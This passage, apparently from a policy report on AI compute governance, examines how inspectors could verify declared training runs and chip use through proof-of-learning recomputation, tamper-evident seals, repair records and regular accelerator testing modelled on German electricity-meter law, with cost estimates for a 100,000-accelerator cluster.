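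Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Ansari traces this method to Jia and colleagues, whose "proof-of-learning" requires the developer to save snapshots during training and record the data used between them. A verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training steps with the same data, and compares the result with the next snapshot. If a run has 10,000 such segments and 5% are false, repeating 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding a false one and takes 0.6% of the compute used in the original training.

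The developer may not want to show its data and parameters to a foreign government. Cryptography can in principle prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale. The alternative is to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Even if both sides are honest, the results may not match, because rounding differences between healthy GPUs can grow over many steps. The verifier could accept small differences, but a threshold loose enough to accept every honest developer's results might also let a false record pass.

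The developer could instead make its training exactly repeatable. Meta and ByteDance have done this, and ByteDance's training ran almost as fast as before. But both companies repeated the work on their own hardware with their own software. A trusted data centre would probably need the same GPU model and software versions to get identical results, and the developer would have to use the repeatable settings from the start.

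Even if a run is exactly repeatable, silent data corruption could still cause mismatches. At the rate in ByteDance's clusters, a run on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days would include two or three faulty GPUs on average. Many faults appear rarely, so most segments might still be correct, but a verifier that repeated enough segments would eventually find a mismatch in an honest run. The verifier's own GPUs could be faulty too.

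A mismatch should therefore lead to another test before anyone makes an accusation. The verifier could repeat the segment on different GPUs. If the new results agree with one another but not with the developer's snapshot, the snapshot is wrong, either because of a fault or because somebody falsified it.

The segment after a mismatch starts from the developer's snapshot, including any error, so it should match if the fault has gone away. An isolated mismatch is therefore consistent with a brief fault. A GPU with a persistent fault could cause mismatches in many segments in a row, which would look more like a false record.

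The best evidence would come from the original GPU. Replaying the failed job was the only method that found all of ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs, and a verifier could likewise replay the disputed segment on the GPU that first ran it. The developer would have to record which GPUs had worked on each segment and keep any suspect ones until the verifier had tested them. Operators, however, usually want to repair or return faulty GPUs quickly. If the GPU did not reproduce the error, the dispute would also remain unresolved, because some faults cause errors only extremely rarely.

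Ansari treats the security and efficiency of these proofs as open problems, and does not discuss how to settle a mismatch caused by faulty hardware. An ordinary GPU fault could otherwise cause a diplomatic dispute, so an agreement would need a procedure for settling such mismatches before inspectors began to recompute anything.

### Seals, repairs and replacements

An owner who wanted to defeat a check would have physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The H100's security features offer little protection against such an owner, because Nvidia designed them for customers who share a cloud computer. Ansari argues that the right level of protection depends on the opponent, and that governance hardware does not have to be impossible to break into.

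Protection against companies and well-funded private groups only needs to make cheating more expensive than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Against states, the aim is tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find later. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. The more serious danger is that a state could secretly alter a design or a whole production run, which seals on finished chips would not reveal.

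The most ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. This processor monitors the data going in and out, and can erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if it detects an intrusion. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious because nobody has yet built or tested the design, and cites its inventors' view that strong physical security could take several years. The two estimates may be compatible if the first version is less secure.

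False alarms are another reason to prefer tamper evidence. Suppose the sensors in one of every 1,000 enclosures go off by mistake each year. If the enclosures disabled their chips, the owners of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 working ones a year, worth $2.7 million at the H200's price of about $27,000. If the enclosures only recorded the event, the same mistakes would lead to 100 inspections.

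Seals also complicate repairs, because technicians must break them to open a server. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had about 1.8 hardware interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Operators can fix many of these with a reboot. But if one in ten required a technician to open the server, a cluster of 4,000 servers would have about five broken seals a week, so inspectors could not treat each one as evidence of cheating.

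Putting the seal on each GPU module instead of the whole server would let technicians change cables, fans and power supplies without breaking it. Repairs to the module itself would still need a witness, a new seal and a record of both. The Chip Security Act has a similar option for supervised repairs, but the supervisor is the company that controls the chips. Under a treaty, the other side would probably want its own inspector present, or a repairer both sides trusted.

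Replacements create a similar problem for a register. If a country had a million accelerators and replaced them at the rate of Delta's H100s, about 8,000 entries would change every year. The June text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and a replacement sent from the United States would count as a new export. But the text does not require the record to link the replacement to the failed chip or show what happened to the old one. The register in Ansari's survey would track each chip until it was destroyed, which would solve this problem if inspectors could confirm that the owner had destroyed it.

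## Could regular testing be made a legal duty? The example of electricity meters

Germany already makes owners of electricity meters prove that installed meters still work. The rules cover each meter's design, first use and expiry date, and the retesting of old meters. Most of these steps have an equivalent for accelerators, but several would work badly on hardware that changes every two years and sits in closed buildings.

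### How Germany keeps its meters accurate

The rules are in an act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *MessEG* (2025), and a more detailed ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *MessEV* (2025). Before selling a new meter, the maker must show that it meets the legal requirements, and an outside body may have to check the design, the production or both. Until 2015, new meters also needed an official test before use, but the maker's own assessment then replaced it, according to Eichbehörde Sachsen's *Oft gestellte Fragen zur Anzeigepflicht*, a guide from Saxony's verification authority. Because of this change, the authorities no longer know where new meters are, and users have to notify them within six weeks.

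Each meter has an expiry date. Eichbehörde Sachsen lists eight years for an electronic household meter and 16 for an older one with a rotating disc. Using a meter for billing after that date is illegal, and AGME's *Infoblatt Elektrizität Gas Wasser Wärme*, a leaflet from the German verification authorities, warns of heavy fines. A meter in use can normally be off by twice the error allowed at verification, so if the limit at verification were 2%, the limit in a customer's home would be 4%.

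As the date approaches, the owner can replace the meters, apply for a new test of each one, or apply to extend the date for a whole batch by testing a sample. Sampling is voluntary and meant to save owners money, according to the government's explanation of the ordinance (in the Bundestag's online archive). All meters in a batch must have the same design. The batch passes only if the sample indicates that at least 95% of its meters meet the requirements, with enough margin to stay within the in-service limit for the whole extension. The owner must also start early enough to replace the entire batch before the date if the sample fails.

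Eichbehörde Sachsen's *Fragen und Antworten zur Einführung des neuen Stichprobenverfahrens* (2018) gives an example of a batch of 2,445 electronic meters that are 12 years old. To keep the batch in use for two more years, the owner has to test 125 of the meters, and no more than one can be faulty. If 5% of the batch were faulty, it would pass only about 1% of the time. A batch with 1% faulty meters would still fail about 35% of the time, although it easily meets the requirement that 95% of meters not be faulty. The test protects customers but makes owners replace some good batches. BDEW (2024), the association of German energy companies, has asked for sampling requirements that its members can meet in practice.

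The owner must choose the length of the extension before the test. A longer extension can require smaller errors, and an owner whose meters narrowly fail the test for an eight-year extension cannot switch to a four-year one. The US rule on H200 exports has no such safeguard against trying again after a failure.

An order from Bavaria, VG Dirlewang's *Wasserzähler Baujahr 2019 Eichfristverlängerung bis 31.12.2031*, lets owners keep a batch of water meters built in 2019 in use for twelve years instead of the usual six.

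A repair that could affect accuracy ends a meter's verification early. The owner can keep using the repaired meter if it stays within the in-service limit, if the repairer marks it and notifies the authority, and if the owner applies for a new test at once. If officials find a faulty meter that nobody can fix immediately, they cancel its mark.

### Why the rules suit meters

An electricity meter measures one quantity in a unit everyone accepts. An examiner can send a known amount of electricity through it and compare the reading with that amount. The test is the same whether the customer uses the electricity for heating or cooking.

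The authorities have also had time to learn how meters age. Germany has used official sampling for several decades, according to VDE FNN's *Verlängerung der Eichfrist für Verbrauchsmessgeräte auf Grund von Stichprobenverfahren* (2020), a position paper from the electricity network industry. Electronic meters can get longer extensions if their design has passed a separate qualification procedure. Eichbehörde Sachsen expected the procedure to take several years, because a shorter one could not show how the meters fail.

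The rules also address a conflict of interest, since the meter determines the customer's bill and most customers can't check the meter. Anyone with good reason to doubt a meter can request an official test.

Newer equipment is already causing problems. The association BDEW complains in *Die Hürden des Eichrechts* (2026) that operators of electric-car chargers often need a new verification after maintenance or the theft of a cable. For fast chargers, the authorities expect operators to supply the test equipment, which often costs more than €100,000. The law can also be slow to catch up. The Council of the European Union's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026) records that changes to a 2014 directive on measuring instruments, partly to deal with chargers, were adopted in February 2026. Nvidia brought out several generations of accelerators between the directive and these changes.

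### Where accelerators differ

Design approval would be the easiest step to copy, since chipmakers already run qualification tests and US export law already classifies chips by design. Software updates would be harder. Under the German ordinance, updating a meter's software normally requires official permission, a certificate for the new version and sample checks on the updated meters. VDE FNN's *Mess- und Eichrecht modernisieren, Digitalisierung der Energiewende beschleunigen* calls the legal duties for such updates technically outdated. Similar rules for accelerators could force operators to choose between delaying a security fix and running unapproved software.

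Germany makes an exception for smart-meter gateways, the devices that connect meters to a communication network. Their administrators can update them without separate permission if an outside body has certified the new version and the device runs an officially specified self-test. This exception would be a better model for accelerators than the general rule.

A test before first use is also practical, because operators such as Reflection already run one. But unlike a meter, which is a complete instrument, an accelerator depends on its server, cooling and links. A certificate for the chip alone would not show that the server works, and moving the chip to another server would require a new test.

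Expiry dates would be difficult to set. OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, warns that even for meters the initial period may be too long or too short. With accelerators, a qualification procedure lasting several years might not end until the next generation was on sale. Even for silent errors, the evidence for an interval of about two months is weak.

Sampling would be a poor way to find faulty accelerators. A 95% standard would accept up to 5,000 faulty units in a cluster of 100,000. This is tolerable for meters, because an inaccurate one affects a single bill, but one faulty accelerator can spoil the work of thousands of others. If one accelerator in a thousand were faulty, a batch tested under the Saxon plan would pass more than 99% of the time. Failure would also be expensive, because two faulty chips in the sample could force the owner to replace 2,445 H200s, worth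 about $66 million.

Sampling saves money on meters because someone has to visit a building and remove the meter for each test. Software can test accelerators where they are, so an operator has little reason to test only some of them. A sample could still show whether a particular model is ageing badly, for example by running out of spare memory rows.

A bigger obstacle is that accelerators have no accepted error limit, because their normal speed varies with workload, temperature and power settings. The correctness of their arithmetic is the closest thing to a fixed quantity, but a regulator would still have to specify which calculations to test and how much rounding to allow.

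The maker also writes much of the diagnostic software and decides which chips it will replace under warranty. It therefore has little reason to write a test that many of its own chips would fail. A regulator could write its own test, but it would need accelerators with known faults to check whether the test worked.

German owners must give examiners free and safe access to meters tested on site. Data centres contain customers' data and unpublished models, so their operators would probably resist giving inspectors similar access. An inspector could limit testing to servers that the operator had emptied, but then the operator would know in advance which ones would be tested.

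The German act lets businesses that share a closed site opt out for five years at a time if they all agree, have access to the meter, and have a quality system and a procedure for wrong measurements. This makes sense because everyone who relies on the meter is on the site. Such an exemption would not help a government that wants to check a data centre from outside.

### What four tests a year would cost

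Suppose a law required every server in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators to pass a 2.5-hour test, the longest that Reflection's acceptance test takes. Each round would use 250,000 accelerator-hours. Four rounds a year would use 1 million of the cluster's 876 million accelerator-hours, or about 0.11%, the same as leaving 114 accelerators idle all year. At the H200's price of about $27,000, those 114 would cost $3.1 million, compared with $2.7 billion for all the accelerators in the cluster.

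Operators also need time to move work off each server and back again. If this took an hour, the total would rise to 0.16%.

Interrupting a large job could use much more capacity than the tests themselves. With eight accelerators per server, the cluster has 12,500 servers, and the operator would have to test about 137 a day. If one job used the whole cluster and the operator stopped it for ten minutes a day to swap servers, the stops would use 0.69% of yearly capacity, six times as much as the tests. But at Meta's estimated failure rate, failures would already stop the job about 80 times a day. The operator could swap two servers during each of those stops and lose very little extra time. A law should therefore set a deadline for each server and let the operator choose when to test it. Surprise tests would be harder to cheat but more expensive.

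The law would also need to allow for late inspectors. If a cluster had to sit idle for a week waiting for a test, it would lose 1.9% of its yearly capacity. Germany avoids this problem with electricity meters by letting owners keep using a meter after its expiry date if they applied for the test at least ten weeks before that date.

About 300 of the 100,000 accelerators would develop silent faults each year at the rate seen in ByteDance's clusters. If the tests found 30% of these, as ByteDance's hardware diagnostics did, they would catch 90 and miss 210. Testing would take about 11,000 accelerator-hours per fault caught, while a ten-minute restart of the whole cluster would lose about 17,000 accelerator-hours. The tests would therefore be worth running if each fault they caught would otherwise have caused at least one restart.

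The penalty for failing could cost far more than the testing. Four rounds a year would mean 50,000 server tests. If the test wrongly failed 1% of healthy servers, there would be about 500 false alarms a year. Retesting those servers would use only 10,000 accelerator-hours, but if they had to be scrapped, the owner would lose 4,000 accelerators worth $108 million.

### How many failures to report

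A government might also want operators to report failures. Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes, which comes to about 29,000 reports a year. If officials spent ten minutes on each, this one cluster would need about three full-time staff. They would also learn little about faulty accelerators from most of the reports, because these would include network problems and software crashes.

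The table shows how the number falls if the law requires less. It assumes that numerical errors make up the same share of failures as in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, and that owners replace accelerators at the same rates as on the Delta supercomputer.

| What the operator reports | Reports a year for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| Every failure that interrupts the job | About 29,000 |
| Numerical errors only | About 1,600 |
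| Each accelerator replaced | 400 to 800 |
| A summary every three months | 4 |

None of these reports would include silent faults that nobody had noticed, so a low number would not prove that the hardware was healthy.

In Germany, owners of many meters only have to tell the authority which kinds of meter they use, and supply a list of the individual meters if it asks. A law for accelerators could require the same, plus a report each time an operator permanently removes an accelerator. Operators would keep their other failure records in case an inspector asked for them.

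### Whether operators need a legal duty

Operators already test their accelerators because failures cost them money. They also know their own hardware better than a regulator would, and can add a test soon after they discover a new kind of fault. A legal test would change more slowly, and staff might spend time on passing it instead of finding faults.

German measurement law supports this objection. Bavaria's weights and measures office does not oversee instruments used only inside a company (LMG, *Messgeräteverwendung*, 2021), and a company that trains its own models on its own accelerators is in much the same position. The law also allows exemptions when the parties affected by a measurement are economic equals and know how to check it. A large AI developer renting from a large cloud provider is in a similar situation.

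A duty is more useful where someone other than the owner pays for a fault, or where the owner benefits from hiding one.

Smaller customers who rent accelerators are in much the same position as household electricity customers. They pay by the hour and may have no other servers to compare theirs with. If a GPU runs 28% slower than it should, like the hottest one in Amazon's comparison, a customer pays 39% more for the same work. Competition gives providers some reason to fix slow servers, but only if customers can tell that a server is slow.

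Buyers of used accelerators have a similar problem. The seller may know that a GPU has failed repeatedly, while the buyer sees only that it starts. Disclosing the test history would take little work, because operators already have much of it.

Faults could also harm people who rely on an AI model's answers. This is currently a weaker argument for a general duty, because the studies of silent errors mostly measured damage to the owner's training runs rather than harm to the public.

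Governments also have their own interest in reliable test records, for enforcing export controls and any future agreement on AI. If an owner blames a fault for a missing chip or missing computing time, the records would help inspectors check whether the fault was real, and would help honest owners defend themselves. An operator has little commercial reason to keep such records once the server is working again.

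The case for a legal duty to test regularly is therefore strongest for accelerators that are rented, second-hand, or subject to export conditions or a treaty. It is weak when a company is risking only its own work.

### Keeping and disclosing test records

The simplest law would require operators to keep their test records and show them to a regulator or customer. It would not need a pass mark, so it could cover any accelerator, including gaming cards in large clusters and new systems that nobody yet knows how to grade. German meter users already have to keep proof of repairs and other changes for up to five years.

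Each record would need to include the serial number, the software version, the test settings and the result. The records could reveal contradictions, such as a chip that the owner lists as working but the maker lists as returned. They could also show that a server had failed the same test several times before the owner rented it out.

The records could not prove that the operator ran the tests honestly, because the operator would write them. A manufacturer could make forgery harder by having the chip sign its own test results, but the A100 has no suitable key for this.

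### Accredited self-testing with audits

A stricter law could let operators test their own accelerators under official supervision, as Germany does with meters. Stadtwerke Karlsruhe, a municipal utility, runs state-recognised test centres for electricity, gas, water and heat meters. The ordinance requires such centres to work independently of the rest of the company, and their staff's pay cannot depend on the number or results of their tests. When a centre tests a sample of meters to extend their expiry date, the authority can supervise the test and set rules for choosing the sample.

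For accelerators, this would suit established models such as the A100, H100 and H200 in large data centres. Operators of newer systems, such as the GB200 NVL72, could at first just report their test results.

Auditors could watch the operator retest a random sample of servers instead of repeating every test. If 1% of all the servers would fail, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. With eight accelerators per server, retesting the sample would use 6,000 accelerator-hours, compared with 250,000 for a full round. A failure would not prove that the operator had falsified the earlier record, because the fault could have developed since. A failure rate much higher than the operator had reported would be better evidence of falsification.

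The regulator would also have to check how many faults the operator's tests miss. In Germany, laboratories that measure people's exposure to radiation must regularly take part in comparison measurements organised by PTB, the national metrology institute, and report their results to the authority. Similarly, an institute could send each operator a mix of healthy accelerators and ones with known faults, and count how many of the faulty ones the operator identified.

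With those checks, accredited self-testing could show that an operator's servers had done certain calculations correctly and at a certain speed on a certain date. It could also show how often the test was wrong. It could not rule out rare faults that the test did not trigger.

### Tests by an outside laboratory

An outside laboratory can give stronger evidence about an individual accelerator, because the owner neither runs the test nor controls the software. Laboratory testing would suit single cards and eight-GPU servers that are already being moved, for example before export, at resale or after a major repair. The laboratory could confirm a unit's model and memory, check its calculations, and compare its speed with that of a known healthy unit. Like the H200 test before export, this test could provide little evidence of what happened to the unit afterwards.

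Routine laboratory tests of a whole cluster would be far too expensive. If each server were away for two weeks, four times a year, the owner would lose 15% of the cluster's capacity, compared with 0.11% for the same tests on site. Systems that fill a whole rack would be even harder to move, so the laboratory would have to send staff and equipment to the data centre.

A laboratory would be most useful for settling disputes. If a customer thought a rented server was faulty and the provider disagreed, either could ask for an independent test, as people in Germany can with an electricity meter. The German ordinance requires the examiner to take into account how the meter was being used. For an accelerator, the laboratory would need to recreate the temperature, software and workload under which the fault appeared.
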